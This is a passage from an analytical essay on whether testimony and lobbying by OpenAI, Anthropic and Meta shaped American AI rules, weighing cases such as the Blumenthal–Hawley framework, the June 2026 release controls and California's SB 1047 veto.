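Federal disclosures show that the newer companies quickly increased their lobbying. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Anthropic's reported spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta, which had much more business before Congress, reported more than $24 million in 2024. The disclosures list the subjects of lobbying but not the cost of each, so they don't show how much a company spent on rules for frontier AI. They also leave out lobbying of state governments.

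The Straits Times reported that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political action committee aligned with Trump. The donation was personal, but it was about 14 times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in 2024. Its size does not prove that it bought a policy, and OpenAI still had to delay GPT-5.6.

In 2023 OpenAI had a small lobbying budget and a chief executive whom senators were eager to hear. Its testimony may have been its most effective form of influence that year. But a company's letters and drafts were a much better guide than its testimony to how it would respond to a bill.

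### How to tell whether testimony caused a measure

A resemblance between testimony and a later law is weak evidence of influence, because researchers, officials and advocates were discussing many of the same ideas. The case for influence is stronger if the measure soon followed the testimony, borrowed unusual wording or details from it, and had an author who credited it, but weaker if something else explains the measure equally well.

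The Blumenthal–Hawley framework of September 2023, which never became law, is the proposal most likely to have been influenced by company testimony. It came less than four months after Altman testified, and Blumenthal linked its proposals to comments by Altman and other witnesses. Academics had wanted licences too, but it is still reasonable to conclude that company testimony helped to shape the framework.

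The release controls of June 2026 are a weak example of testimony becoming policy, though they resemble the licence Altman requested. They came three years later, and by then he had turned against prior approval. Trump's order selects models by their hacking abilities, which were not among the examples Altman gave Ossoff. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos and its hacking abilities in April 2026 is a much better explanation, and Bullock dates the change in Washington to that month.

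Most of the other measures are closer to the weak example. The White House met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft on 4 May 2023, 12 days before Altman testified, so its talks with the companies began before the hearing. SB 53 drew on a report by experts Newsom appointed after his veto. CAISI closely matches Amodei's request, but Britain was setting up its own testing body at the same time, and the Biden administration announced the American one around the Bletchley summit.

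### Setting the agenda or delaying the law

One view is that hearings matter because they introduce legislators to ideas they may use much later. The 2026 bills support this. Proposals for licences, outside testers and incident reports were all on the Senate record by the end of 2023, so members could draw on these proposals when Mythos and the summer's security incidents made Congress more willing to act. Events explain the timing of the bills better than testimony does, but testimony may have influenced what was in them. It is impossible to say how much, since Bengio, Russell and Marcus had also put many of the same ideas on the record.

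Critics of the companies argue that the hearings helped delay binding rules, because executives who asked for regulation seemed cooperative, making it easier for legislators to accept promises and postpone a law. The companies then opposed or weakened specific bills. The September accord fits this pattern, because the companies made new promises just as advocates were calling for compulsory audits. Hashim feared that Anthropic's draft bill would have a similar effect, producing a weak law when a strong one was possible.

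There is no clear example of a federal bill that had enough support to pass until legislators decided to rely on the companies' promises. Critics would need one to show that testimony caused the delay. Different parties controlled the House and the Senate in 2023 and 2024, so Congress might well have passed nothing even if Altman had not testified.

SB 1047 is better evidence of delay, because Governor Newsom vetoed it after both houses of California's legislature had passed it, and the state enacted a weaker law a year later. OpenAI had argued that frontier rules should come from the federal government, although the federal government was not close to making any. Newsom gave his own reasons for the veto, including that the bill regulated models by their size and cost regardless of how people used them. OpenAI made its argument in a letter to the bill's author, not as a witness before Congress.
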